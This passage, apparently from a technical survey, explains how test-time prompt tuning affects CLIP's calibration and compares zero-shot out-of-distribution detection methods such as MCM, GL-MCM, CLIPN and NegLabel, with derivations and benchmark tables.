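Matching these distributions instead of the softmax outputs raised accuracy on clean images from 45.1% to 54.2%, and under a strong attack from 28.8% to 30.6%. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the loss gave only 36.7% and 24.4%. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, the method had 3.0% accuracy under a standard attack, compared with 11.9% for an older defence. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's similarities for such images are too poor to be worth preserving.

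### Tuning on a single test image

CoOp needs labelled images. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022), needs none, because it adapts the prompt to each image as the image arrives:

1. Make 64 views of the image, consisting of the original and 63 randomly altered copies.
2. Classify every view with the prompt "a photo of a".
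3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which are the most certain ones.
4. Average their label probabilities.
5. Change the prompt vectors by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of this average.
6. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) is based on the idea that a good prompt should give the same answer for every view of an image. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested TPT with CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet and ten specialized datasets. Average accuracy rose from 63.95% to 65.19%, but ECE rose from 4.33% to 11.30%.

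### Why lower entropy inflates confidence

Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is zero when one label has all the probability, whether or not that label is correct. The case of two labels shows how this differs from training with correct answers. Let g be the gap between their logits and p the probability of the leading label. The slope of the entropy with respect to g is

−g · p · (1 − p).

This is negative for every positive gap, so a small step that lowers the entropy always widens the gap. For cross-entropy, take a group of images with the same p, and let a be the share for which the leading label is correct. The average slope is

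−a·(1 − p) + (1 − a)·p = p − a.

Minimising cross-entropy therefore widens the gap when confidence p is below accuracy a and narrows it when p is above a. The gap stops changing at p = a, where the model is calibrated. The slope of the entropy doesn't depend on a, so minimising entropy keeps widening the gap, limited only by taking one step per image.

Averaging over views limits this a little, because the averaged prediction can be confident only if the views agree. But TPT discards the views with uncertain predictions before averaging, and the model often makes the same mistake on different views of one image.

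Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, found that test-time prompt tuning lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for wrong ones, so it raised the model's confidence in its mistakes almost as much as in its correct answers. On DTD, wrong predictions had an average confidence of 0.61.

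They also point to a mismatch between steps 5 and 6, since TPT tunes the prompt on the altered views but predicts the label from the original image. For 20.9% of images, the altered views and the original image still gave different labels after tuning.

Methods that increase confidence more strongly worsen calibration more. *Test-Time Low Rank Adaptation via Confidence Maximization for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Imam, Gani and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the encoder's attention weights instead of the prompt, using a weighted entropy loss that maximizes confidence. In Liang and colleagues' tests, this method had an ECE of 28.60% and an accuracy of 64.48%.

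### Spreading the labels or limiting the logits

Most fixes keep the entropy objective and add a second term. C-TPT, from Yoon and colleagues, rewards prompts that spread the label embeddings away from their mean. O-TPT pushes the embeddings towards being at right angles, and A-TPT and SoC use other measures of angular separation. *D-TPT* (2025) instead limits the influence of a few dominant dimensions of the embeddings.

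*Prompting without Panic* argues that a naive starting prompt makes TPT overfit the single test image. It reports an average ECE of 4.11% with a better starting prompt and an added penalty, compared with 11.7% for TPT and 6.12% for C-TPT.

It isn't obvious why spreading the labels reduces overconfidence, since a wider spread tends to raise confidence. The extra term may work mainly by reducing the entropy term's share of the single gradient step, so that the prompt changes less in the direction that inflates confidence. If so, it should also reduce the gain in accuracy, and the measurements fit this.

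SaLS leaves the tuning unchanged and instead rescales the tuned logits so that the range from lowest to highest is no wider than in the zero-shot model. This preserves the predictions but only weakly constrains confidence. For example, logits of 28, 25 and 22 have the same range as 28, 22 and 22, but the first set gives a confidence of 0.95 and the second gives 0.995.

### Matching zero-shot confidence

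Liang and colleagues observed that TPT changes accuracy by little more than a percentage point, so confidences that were calibrated for the zero-shot predictions should be nearly calibrated for the new ones. They first tried keeping TPT's label for each image and reporting the zero-shot confidence with it. This gave a lower ECE than either SaLS or C-TPT, but the confidence may be for a different label from the one reported.

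Their method, CoTS (Confidence-based Temperature Scaling), avoids this by fitting a temperature for each image. It takes the altered views on which the tuned model is most certain, and finds the T that minimizes the average of

(tuned confidence at T − zero-shot confidence)².

It then divides the tuned logits of the original image by T. Suppose tuning increases the lead of "dog" over "cat" from 3 logits to 5, and its lead over "horse" from 6 to 10. Confidence then rises from 0.95 to 0.993. If the leads grow by the same factor in the selected views, T is 1.67, and dividing by it returns confidence to 0.95. The division can't change the predicted label, and the method needs no labels. It adds about 0.05 seconds to the 0.2 seconds that TPT takes per image.

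The table gives averages for CLIP-B/16 over the 11 datasets and over four variants of ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy, 11 datasets | ECE, 11 datasets | Accuracy, ImageNet variants | ECE, ImageNet variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.95% | 4.33% | 57.22% | 4.98% |
| TPT | 65.19% | 11.30% | 60.74% | 11.90% |
| SaLS | 65.20% | 9.94% | 60.74% | 10.98% |
| C-TPT | 64.57% | 5.23% | 59.25% | 6.67% |
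| O-TPT | 64.05% | 4.77% | 57.51% | 4.97% |
| A-TPT | 64.12% | 4.33% | 58.20% | 4.34% |
| SoC | 63.95% | 4.31% | 58.12% | 4.87% |
| CoTS | 65.19% | 4.28% | 60.74% | 5.30% |

Liang and colleagues argue that much of the earlier progress only brought calibration back to where it was before tuning, and gave up accuracy to do so. Their results on the 11 datasets support this. SoC has the same average accuracy as the zero-shot model and almost the same ECE, so tuning with it brings almost no benefit on these two measures. The ImageNet variants are a partial exception. On these, A-TPT has higher accuracy and lower ECE than the zero-shot model. Its ECE is also lower than that of CoTS, but its accuracy is 2.5 points below that of CoTS.

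How well the spread-based methods work also depends on the starting prompt. When Liang and colleagues started TPT from a prompt trained with CoOp, the ECE on the 11 datasets was 17.46%. C-TPT reduced it only to 10.56%, while CoTS reduced it to 5.61%.

### When zero-shot confidence is wrong

CoTS uses zero-shot confidence as its target, so it tends to reproduce the errors in that confidence. On DTD, TPT raised the ECE from 8.24% to 20.96%, and CoTS lowered it to 6.67%. On EuroSAT, TPT raised it from 7.10% to 20.15%, and CoTS lowered it to 7.58%. The errors that remain with CoTS on both datasets are well above the average, as they were before tuning.

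The problem is clearer with a weaker encoder. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify, the zero-shot ResNet-50 had an ECE of 21.24%, and CoTS reduced it only to 17.52%.

Matching zero-shot confidence can undo an improvement in calibration. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, TPT lowered B/16's ECE from 5.91% to 4.36% with almost no change in accuracy, which suggests that the untuned model had been underconfident. CoTS raised the ECE back up to 6.13%. For an overconfident model, such as the L/14 trained on LAION-400M, restoring zero-shot confidence would restore the overconfidence. If the user has labels for a suitable dataset, applying a fitted temperature to the zero-shot model first would give CoTS a better target.

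Choi and colleagues show that test-time tuning can leave a model better calibrated than it was before tuning. They drop the entropy objective and train the prompt so that the prediction for the original image matches the average prediction over the altered views. Before averaging, they sharpen confident predictions and soften uncertain ones, using a temperature of about 0.6 at confidence 0.95 and about 5 at confidence 0.5. If the views disagree, the average is uncertain, so matching it does not push the original prediction toward higher confidence.

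Over ten datasets, this gave an accuracy of 65.71% and an ECE of 3.65%, compared with 63.41% and 4.67% for their zero-shot model. The ECE fell from 8.50% without tuning to 5.68% on DTD, but rose from 7.40% to 9.56% on EuroSAT, so agreement between views is not a reliable guide there either. Choi and colleagues haven't tested how sensitive the result is to the temperature range, which they set by hand at 0.1 to 10.

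Test-time tuning may be less worthwhile with a more accurate encoder. In Liang and colleagues' tests, TPT raised SigLIP's average accuracy only from 74.06% to 74.38%.

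## Detecting unfamiliar images from the known labels alone

Temperature scaling and prompt tuning can make CLIP's confidence more accurate for images that fit one of the labels. A detector can use the same image-text cosine similarities to reject images that fit none of the labels. The simplest detector needs no training and no examples of unfamiliar images.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues called their detector maximum concept matching (MCM). It works as follows:

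1. Put each of the K known labels into a template such as "this is a photo of a dog" and embed the sentences.
2. Embed the image and compute its cosine with every label.
3. Apply a softmax to the cosines with τ = 1.
4. Take the highest probability as the image's score.
5. Accept the image if the score is at least λ, a threshold that 95% of a sample of ID images pass. Otherwise reject it as OOD.
6. Give an accepted image the label with the highest cosine.

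The sample in step 5 needs no class labels, but someone has to check that every image in it fits some label on the list. *TTL* (2026) avoids this check by setting the threshold from the test images. It assumes that their scores form two peaks and picks the λ that minimizes the variance of the scores above λ plus the variance of the scores below it. This rule can fail when there is only one peak. If every image were ID and the scores followed a bell curve, the sum would be lowest at the middle, and the detector would reject half the images.

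### Why detection uses a temperature of 1

CLIP classifies with a temperature of τ = 0.01, but the predicted label would be the same at any temperature. A detector, however, compares scores between images, and the temperature can change which of two images scores higher.

Write c_max for an image's highest cosine and c̄ for the mean of its K cosines. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential gives

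score = 1 / Σⱼ exp( −(c_max − cⱼ)/τ ).

If τ is large compared with the differences between cosines, each exponential is close to 1 − (c_max − cⱼ)/τ, and the score becomes

score ≈ (1/K) · ( 1 + (c_max − c̄)/τ ).

K and τ are the same for every image, so the score ranks images by how far the highest cosine lies above the mean. Ming and colleagues observed that nearly all of CLIP's cosines lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The differences between cosines therefore seldom exceed 0.2, and even a τ of 1 is large by comparison. This also explains why the researchers got similar results with every τ from 0.5 to 100.

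If τ is small, labels with cosines well below c_max barely affect the score. If only one other label has a cosine close to c_max, the score is about 1 / (1 + exp(−(c_max − c₂)/τ)), where c₂ is that label's cosine, so images are ranked by the gap c_max − c₂. The score is lower if several labels are equally close.

The two rankings can disagree. Here are two images with four labels each:

| Cosines | Highest minus mean | Lead over the runner-up | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
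|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.27, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.0675 | 0.01 | 0.267 | 0.73 |
| 0.22, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.0225 | 0.03 | 0.256 | 0.87 |

The first row could be a photograph of a dog when the labels are "dog", "puppy", "piano" and "lorry". The second could be a photograph of a tree, which resembles one of the labels slightly more than the others. The dog scores higher at τ = 1, and the tree scores higher at τ = 0.01. A detector needs the ranking at τ = 1. It only has to determine whether any label fits, so it doesn't matter that "dog" and "puppy" fit equally well.

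The dog's score of 0.267 would be absurd as a confidence, since guessing among four labels gives 0.25, but a good detection score need not be a calibrated probability. A user who wants both can compute two softmaxes from the same cosines, using τ = 1 to accept or reject the image and τ = 0.01·T, where T is the fitted temperature, to report a confidence.

The best τ may still depend on the task. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies MCM to medical images, treats τ as a setting that varies with the dataset.

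### What the theorem proves

Ming and colleagues also give a theorem in support of the softmax. It compares MCM with a detector that accepts an image whenever its highest cosine exceeds a threshold λ₀, and it assumes that an OOD image is about equally similar to all the labels below the top one. More exactly, the second-highest cosine c₂ exceeds the average over all labels except the top one by less than some δ, for every OOD image. Then MCM accepts no more OOD images than the other detector at any τ above

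λ·(K − 1)·(λ₀ + δ − c₂) / (Kλ − 1).

The proof uses the fact that exp(−a) is never less than 1 − a. If an image's MCM score is above λ, the differences c_max − cⱼ must therefore add up to more than τ·(K − 1/λ). By the assumption, they add up to less than (K − 1)·(c_max − c₂ + δ). Together, these two facts mean that any OOD image that MCM accepts has

c_max > c₂ − δ + τ·(K − 1/λ) / (K − 1).

Once τ passes the bound, the right-hand side is at least λ₀, so the other detector accepts the image too.

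Ming and colleagues checked the bound with 100 ImageNet classes as the known labels and plant photographs as OOD images. From their plots they estimated λ₀ at 0.26, δ at 0.03, c₂ at 0.23 and λ at 0.011. These values give a bound of 0.65, below the τ of 1 that they used. But the bound is very sensitive to λ because Kλ − 1 is close to zero. With λ = 0.0105 the bound is about 1.25, and the condition fails. The condition holds only if λ is above roughly 0.0106, and an estimate from a plot is hardly precise enough to distinguish that from 0.011.

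Raising τ wouldn't satisfy the condition. The threshold λ has to let 95% of ID images pass, so it moves towards 1/K as τ rises, and the bound then grows in proportion to τ. τ therefore cancels out, and the condition requires the highest cosine to exceed the mean by more than about λ₀ + δ − c₂, here 0.06, in 95% of ID images. The formula also treats c₂ as a single number, although it varies between images.

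The theorem gives a condition that guarantees the softmax doesn't hurt, so the softmax wouldn't necessarily be harmful if the condition failed. It also doesn't compare τ = 1 with τ = 0.01. The better argument for MCM comes from the same experiment, in which the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points.

### Results with short and long label lists

The main experiment used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known labels. The OOD images were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and close-ups from Textures. MCM's average AUROC was 90.77% with CLIP-B/16 and 91.49% with CLIP-L/14, and its average FPR95 was 42.74% and 38.17%, respectively. The larger model did better on the first three collections and slightly worse on Textures, where it accepted 59.88% of the OOD images. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language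 Model Era*, point out that the OOD subjects in this benchmark are very different from ImageNet's, which may make them easy to reject.

Ming and colleagues repeated the test with other label lists and the same four OOD collections. The table compares MCM with the highest cosine similarity alone, for CLIP-B/16.

| Known labels | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, highest cosine | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, highest cosine |
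|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 car models | 99.89% | 99.98% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| 37 pet breeds | 99.62% | 99.95% | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| 101 foods | 99.43% | 99.28% | 1.86% | 2.37% |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 99.78% | 99.46% | 0.33% | 2.22% |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 99.32% | 97.71% | 2.60% | 13.93% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 90.77% | 83.59% | 42.74% | 69.08% |

The softmax greatly improves detection with ImageNet's labels but slightly worsens it with car and pet labels. The derivation suggests that this is because MCM subtracts the overall level of the cosines. With the 196 car labels, that level is good evidence, because a photograph of any car resembles all of them and a photograph of a meadow resembles none. ImageNet's labels cover so many subjects that the level carries little information about whether an image belongs, so subtracting it mostly removes noise. Ming and colleagues didn't test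 this explanation, but the highest cosine is also worth trying when the list of labels is narrow.

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) tested both scores on a newer, larger CLIP (size H), using six OOD collections chosen for their small overlap with ImageNet. MCM reached 92.46% AUROC and the highest cosine similarity reached 89.65%, so the softmax still helped, but by less than in 2022. Both the encoder and the OOD images had changed, and either could explain the smaller difference.

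### Distance to other images

MCM compares an image with text. An older method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the image with other images. From labelled ID images, it computes the mean image embedding μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how embeddings vary around their class means. The score of a new embedding z is the negative of its smallest distance,

minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

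The inverse matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where embeddings of the same class vary a lot. With CLIP-B/16's image encoder and ImageNet's classes, Ming and colleagues measured an AUROC of 73.14% for this method, compared with 90.77% for MCM. They warn that inverting the covariance matrix takes a lot of computation and that the matrix is inaccurate when images are scarce.

The gap was much smaller in Adaloglou and colleagues' tests, where the Mahalanobis distance reached 90.05% and MCM 92.46%. A relative version, which subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all classes, reached 91.25%. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance beat MCM on texture photographs, by 94.76% to 91.75%, but its average FPR95 was far worse, at 56.70% against 35.22%. The result from 2022 therefore overstates the weakness of image embeddings, but text remains the better starting point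 for someone without labelled images.

### Entropy, energy and other summaries of the cosines

The highest softmax probability is only one way to turn K cosines into a score. Ming and colleagues compared several on ImageNet with CLIP-B/16:

| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability (MCM) | 90.77% | 42.74% |
| Highest cosine | 83.59% | 69.08% |
| Variance of the cosines | 73.04% | 78.11% |
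| Lead over the runner-up | 70.22% | 89.19% |
| Entropy of the softmax | 62.29% | 92.37% |

As τ shrinks, MCM approaches ranking images by the top label's lead over the runner-up, and the poor result of that ranking supports choosing a large τ. ImageNet has many pairs of similar classes, so even a clear ID photograph often has a close runner-up. With 1,000 labels, MCM at τ = 0.01 would fall somewhere between the two rankings.

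Low entropy should indicate an ID image. For large τ, entropy is approximately

log K − (variance of the cosines) / (2τ²),

so at τ = 1 entropy and variance should rank images almost identically. The 11-point difference between them in the table is therefore odd. Ming and colleagues may have used another temperature for the entropy, or rounding errors may have interfered, since at τ = 1 the entropies of all images lie within about 0.005 of each other. Variance is a weak score in any case, because it depends on how much the hundreds of wrong labels differ among themselves. In Miller and colleagues' experiment with missing labels, entropy did slightly better than the highest probability, so it can work in other settings.

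The energy score is

E = τ · log Σᵢ exp(cᵢ/τ).

MCM's score equals exp((c_max − E)/τ), so it depends on the difference between the highest cosine, c_max, and the energy, E. The energy alone lacks that comparison. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) notes that at τ = 1 the energy lies between c_max and c_max + log K. For 1,000 labels, log K is 6.9, so this range is far wider than the 0.2 or so by which the cosines differ. At this temperature, the energy is close to log K plus the mean cosine, so it ranks images by their average similarity to all the labels. At a very low τ, it approaches the highest cosine.

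*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUROC of 79.57% for energy and 90.82% for MCM, using zero-shot CLIP-B/16 on the same benchmark.

The order reverses for classifiers trained on labelled images, where energy detects OOD images better than the highest softmax probability. Ming and colleagues trained a linear layer on CLIP-B/16's image features with ImageNet's labels. The energy of its logits gave an AUROC of 92.26%, better than MCM, while its highest softmax probability gave only 82.04%. They explain that cross-entropy training pushes the correct logit far above the others, so applying a softmax exaggerates confidence. CLIP's cosines for an OOD image are nearly uniform, and in that case comparing labels through a softmax helps.

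### Adding scores for parts of the image

A photograph of a stretcher usually shows people too. CLIP's image embedding mixes everything in the picture, so the people can lower the match with "stretcher" enough for MCM to reject it. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a second score for small regions. CLIP-B/16 divides an image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches, and its final layers combine their features into one embedding. GL-MCM also projects each patch's own features into the space shared with text, which gives a cosine cᵢₖ between patch i and label k. The combined score is

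MCM score + w · max over i and k of [ exp(cᵢₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) ],

with τ = 1. The weight w was 0.5 for ImageNet, where the main object usually dominates, and 1 for the two collections of busier scenes, COCO and Pascal VOC. In those two tests, every ID image showed objects from one known class together with objects from unknown classes. Each cell gives the average AUROC, then FPR95.

| Known labels from | Whole image (MCM) | Patches only | Both (GL-MCM) |
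|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.77%, 42.74% | 73.73%, 73.59% | 91.51%, 35.25% |
| COCO | 85.55%, 73.96% | 83.74%, 65.30% | 87.94%, 62.21% |
| Pascal VOC | 92.86%, 38.88% | 88.08%, 48.72% | 93.81%, 31.12% |

On ImageNet, adding the patch score hardly changed AUROC but removed about a sixth of the accepted OOD images. One would expect this if it mainly raises the scores of difficult ID images, which determine the 95% threshold. Patches alone did badly on ImageNet, probably because 196 patches and 1,000 labels offer many chances for an accidental match. On Textures, adding the patch score slightly lowered AUROC, from 86.11% to 85.54%.

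The choice of w also depends on what the user counts as ID, which no benchmark can determine. A large w suits someone who wants every picture that contains a stretcher, and a small w suits someone who wants only pictures that are mainly of stretchers.

### Moving the labels towards the images

Because of the modality gap, even a good text embedding lies far from the embeddings of the images it describes. Hu and colleagues argue that text therefore represents a class poorly. With labelled images, one could train a vector for each class, called a prototype, by minimizing cross-entropy. They prove that each optimal prototype is a weighted sum of image embeddings, with positive weights for images of its own class and negative weights for the others. A text embedding r generally has a part that no weighted sum of image embeddings can produce. If the remaining part has length ℓ, the squared distance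 between r and the optimal prototype is at least 2(1 − ℓ).

This bound is of little use for real datasets. CLIP-B/16 embeddings have 512 dimensions, so any 512 linearly independent image embeddings span the whole space, which makes the bound zero. Even if the images did not span the space, the component of r outside their span would be orthogonal to every image embedding and would not affect r's dot product with any of them. Text embeddings may still be poor prototypes, but only experiments can show this.

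Hu and colleagues' method learns prototypes from unlabelled test images as they arrive. Most of their results also use negative labels, but one version needs only the known ones:

1. Start each prototype wₖ at the text embedding of its label.
2. For each new image z, compute the label probabilities pₖ from the text embeddings. Skip the updates in steps 3 and 4 if the highest is below a threshold.
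3. Compute probabilities qₖ from the current prototypes, with a temperature κ.
4. Add (η/κ)·(pₖ − qₖ)·z to each wₖ, where η is the step size, and rescale it to length 1.
5. Score the image as in MCM, with the prototypes in place of the text embeddings.

If CLIP's confidence that a photograph shows a dog is higher than the confidence computed from the prototypes, step 4 moves the "dog" prototype towards the photograph's embedding. With the published settings (initially η = 0.1, κ = 0.05), the first accepted image adds nearly twice its embedding to the prototype. From then on, the prototype is more like an image embedding than a text embedding. The updates get smaller as more images pass the threshold.

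With CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet, this raised average AUROC from 90.82% to 92.13% and lowered FPR95 from 43.93% to 30.48%. On iNaturalist, FPR95 fell from 32.20% to 7.45%, but on Places, AUROC dropped from 90.31% to 88.61%. One possible cause is that OOD images can also pass the threshold. For example, if CLIP confidently labels a wolf "dog", the "dog" prototype moves towards wolves, and later wolves score higher. The two methods may also differ in temperature as well as in prototypes, since the published settings use τ = 0.01 but the MCM figures nearly match those Ming and colleagues got with τ = 1.

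A simpler way to use unlabelled images is to gather them beforehand. Pseudo-label probing uses CLIP to label a set of ID images, then trains a linear classifier on those labels. In Adaloglou and colleagues' comparison, it reached 94.45% AUROC and 27.29% FPR95, compared with 92.46% and 35.22% for MCM. The classifier's score for an image doesn't depend on which images came before, but the user needs enough ID images to train it.

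### Combining original and tuned embeddings

With a few labelled images per class, a user can tune CLIP and keep the original as a check. *COOkeD* takes a related approach: *COOkeD* (2025) combines zero-shot CLIP with classifiers trained on ID images and computes its score much as MCM does. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, instead combine two versions of CLIP. They keep the original image embedding z₀ and text embedding t₀, and train a second pair, zₐ and tₐ, on the labelled images. The new similarity between an image and a label is

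(z₀ + zₐ)·(t₀ + tₐ) = z₀·t₀ + z₀·tₐ + zₐ·t₀ + zₐ·tₐ.

They scale these sums by CLIP's logit scale, train with cross-entropy, and use the energy over all labels as the detection score. The idea is that tuning may teach the model to rely on a feature, such as a typical background, that also occurs in OOD images. An OOD image with that feature would get a high zₐ·tₐ, but the terms that involve the original embeddings should stay low.

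The table shows what each term contributed with CLIP-B/16 on the four usual OOD collections, averaged over three training runs.

| Terms in the sum | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| z₀·t₀ (original only) | 90.66% | 42.63% |
| zₐ·tₐ (tuned only) | 89.70% | 45.88% |
| z₀·t₀ + zₐ·tₐ | 90.00% | 46.61% |
| zₐ·t₀ + zₐ·tₐ | 90.85% | 41.77% |
| z₀·tₐ + zₐ·tₐ | 94.60% | 21.37% |
| All except z₀·t₀ | 95.06% | 19.86% |
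| All four | 95.72% | 18.53% |

Adding the original model's score to the tuned model's score did not improve detection. Nearly all the gain came from z₀·tₐ, which compares the original image embedding with the trained prompt. AUROC in the last two rows differs by less than the standard deviation across runs, so the term that uses only the original model may not be needed. CoOp, which also trains on labelled images, reached 90.03% in the same study, so training on labelled images doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

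Tamang and colleagues also prove that the combined similarity can't be high if tuning has turned an embedding far from its original direction. Their result guarantees that a threshold can separate images whose embeddings have turned by more than an angle δ from images whose image and text embeddings all lie within an angle ε of each other, provided that δ is more than twice ε. But even a well-matched image and text can be about 74 degrees apart in the original CLIP, so tuning would have to turn an embedding by about 148 degrees, almost to the opposite direction, before the guarantee applied. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

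## Adding labels for what the image might otherwise be

A detector that uses only the known labels has to conclude from a weak match that an image fits none of them. Negative labels, like the random strings that Miller and colleagues added, give it something else to match. Real words can serve the same purpose, such as "tree" for a photograph of a tree. The detector then scores an image by the share of its similarity that falls on the known labels:

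score = Σ exp(s·c) over known labels / ( Σ exp(s·c) over known labels + Σ exp(s·c) over negative labels ),

where c is the cosine of the image with a label and s is the logit scale. Suppose the known labels are "dog", "cat" and "horse", the negative labels are "tree" and "bridge", and s is 100.

| Picture | dog | cat | horse | tree | bridge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.9999 |
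| A tree | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.0001 |
| A wolf | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.9998 |

With only the known labels, a softmax would give the first two pictures the same probabilities. The negative labels separate them easily, but they don't help with the wolf picture, which is still closer to "dog" than to any other label on the list. Adding the label "wolf", which has a cosine of 0.29 with that picture, would lower the picture's score to 0.05.

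With negative labels, an accepted image still gets the known label with the highest cosine similarity. These labels are hard to choose without knowing what the unfamiliar images will show.

### When the names are known in advance

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assumed that the user knows the names of the OOD classes but has no pictures of them. They used CLIP-B/32 with CIFAR-100's classes as the known labels and CIFAR-10's images as OOD. AUROC was 69.49% with the known labels alone and 94.68% with CIFAR-10's class names added as negative labels. With the two datasets swapped, adding negative labels raised AUROC from 89.17% to 94.68%. The two results with negative labels must be equal because swapping the label lists changes each score s to 1 − s, and the images that count as OOD are swapped too.

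A rough description of the unwanted images can be enough to detect them. Fort and colleagues added only the word "number" to CIFAR-100's labels to reject photographs of house numbers, which raised AUROC from 93.05% to 99.67%.

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with ImageNet's labels and the names of all the classes in the four usual OOD collections. The original method, which uses τ = 1, reached an AUROC of 84.91%. Lowering τ to 0.01 raised this to 96.88%.

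This is the opposite of what works for MCM. At τ = 1, the score depends roughly on the average cosine with the known labels minus the average cosine with the negative ones, so one excellent match among hundreds of negative labels barely changes it. At τ = 0.01, the few best matches among the known and negative labels determine the score.

### Words generated from the image

ZOC, the method of Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, doesn't need the names. It generates negative labels for each image:

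1. Train a text decoder on captioned photographs from COCO to describe an image from the output of CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen.
2. Run the decoder on the test image. At each position in the description, keep the 35 most probable words instead of just the best one.
3. Use all these words as negative labels, and compute the share of probability that falls on them. A high share means that the image is OOD.

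The decoder doesn't have to produce the object's exact name. For one picture of a boat, it didn't produce "boat", but its other words matched the picture better than the known labels did.

ZOC had an average AUROC of 91.0% over five tests on small datasets, compared with 87.3% for the highest softmax probability from the same CLIP model. A CLIP model fine-tuned on labelled images of the known classes averaged 89.9%.

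The decoder also describes familiar images, which is a weakness. For a photograph of the known class "espresso", it may produce "coffee", which takes probability away from the correct label. This happens more often as the number of known classes grows. Jiang and colleagues built a version for ImageNet in which a multimodal language model described the images and ChatGPT removed words similar to the known labels. Its FPR95 was 85.19%, about twice MCM's 43.93%. Because they replaced much of the original system, this result is only indirect evidence about ZOC, but synonyms are a problem for any method that derives negative labels from the test image.

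### A text encoder trained on negated captions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* that CLIP's similarities hardly distinguish negative labels such as "a photo without a dog" from ordinary ones. They therefore added a second text encoder, initially a copy of CLIP's, and trained it on negated captions from a public collection of about 3 million image-text pairs. They represented the negation words as trainable vectors, as in prompt learning.

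For image i and caption j, let c be the cosine with the ordinary caption and c′ the cosine with the negated one. The probability that the negated caption is the better description is

qᵢⱼ = exp(c′/τ) / ( exp(c/τ) + exp(c′/τ) ).

Training pushes q towards 0 for an image's own caption and towards 1 for the captions of other images. A second loss term moves the ordinary and negated embeddings of each caption apart. At test time, the detector computes the ordinary softmax probabilities pⱼ over the known labels and scores the image by

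Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)·pⱼ.

CLIPN treats 1 minus the score as the probability of an extra "unknown" class and rejects the image if this exceeds every pⱼ, so it doesn't need a threshold fitted to sample images. The rule is lenient when the softmax is confident. If q is 0.9 for every label, the unknown class gets 0.9, but the rule still accepts the image if the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 0.95.

With ImageNet's labels and a B/16 encoder, CLIPN reached an average AUROC of 93.10% and an FPR95 of 31.10%. Wang and colleagues compare this with MCM's published results, but MCM used OpenAI's weights and CLIPN used weights trained on LAION-2B. Among the methods they ran on the LAION weights, scoring images by their highest logit did best, with an AUROC of 88.82% and an FPR95 of 52.49%. CLIPN's improvement over that method better measures what the negated captions contribute.

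CLIPN still counts as zero-shot under Miyai and colleagues' definition, because its training uses no images collected for the known classes. But it must be trained again for every encoder, and Wang and colleagues are unsure whether it works on medical or satellite images.

### Ten thousand words from WordNet

Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, needs neither training nor a description of the image. It selects one fixed set of negative labels from WordNet:

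1. Put each noun and adjective into the template "The nice {word}." and embed it.
2. Compute its cosine with the text embedding of every known label.
3. Record the 95th percentile of these cosines. With 1,000 known labels, this is the word's similarity to roughly the 50th closest one.
4. Keep the 10,000 words for which this number is lowest.

The percentile in step 3 prevents one unusual known label from ruling out a word that is far from all the other known labels. Selection takes a few minutes and happens once for each list of known labels. Scoring with τ = 0.01 then adds about a millisecond per image.

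The table gives the FPR95 that Jiang and colleagues list for each of the four OOD collections. The last row uses the true names of the OOD classes and shows what an ideal choice of words might achieve.

| Method | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20% | 38.80% | 46.20% | 58.50% | 43.93% |
| CLIPN | 23.94% | 26.17% | 33.45% | 40.83% | 31.10% |
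| NegLabel | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| True names | 1.47% | 7.11% | 25.32% | 24.88% | 14.69% |

NegLabel's average lead over CLIPN comes almost entirely from the plant images, and it does slightly worse than CLIPN on Places and Textures. Jiang and colleagues explain that ImageNet's classes are largely animals, objects and food, so words for plants are far from them. Scenes often contain things that ImageNet does have labels for, and even when the added labels are the scenes' true names, a quarter of the Places images are still accepted as in-distribution.

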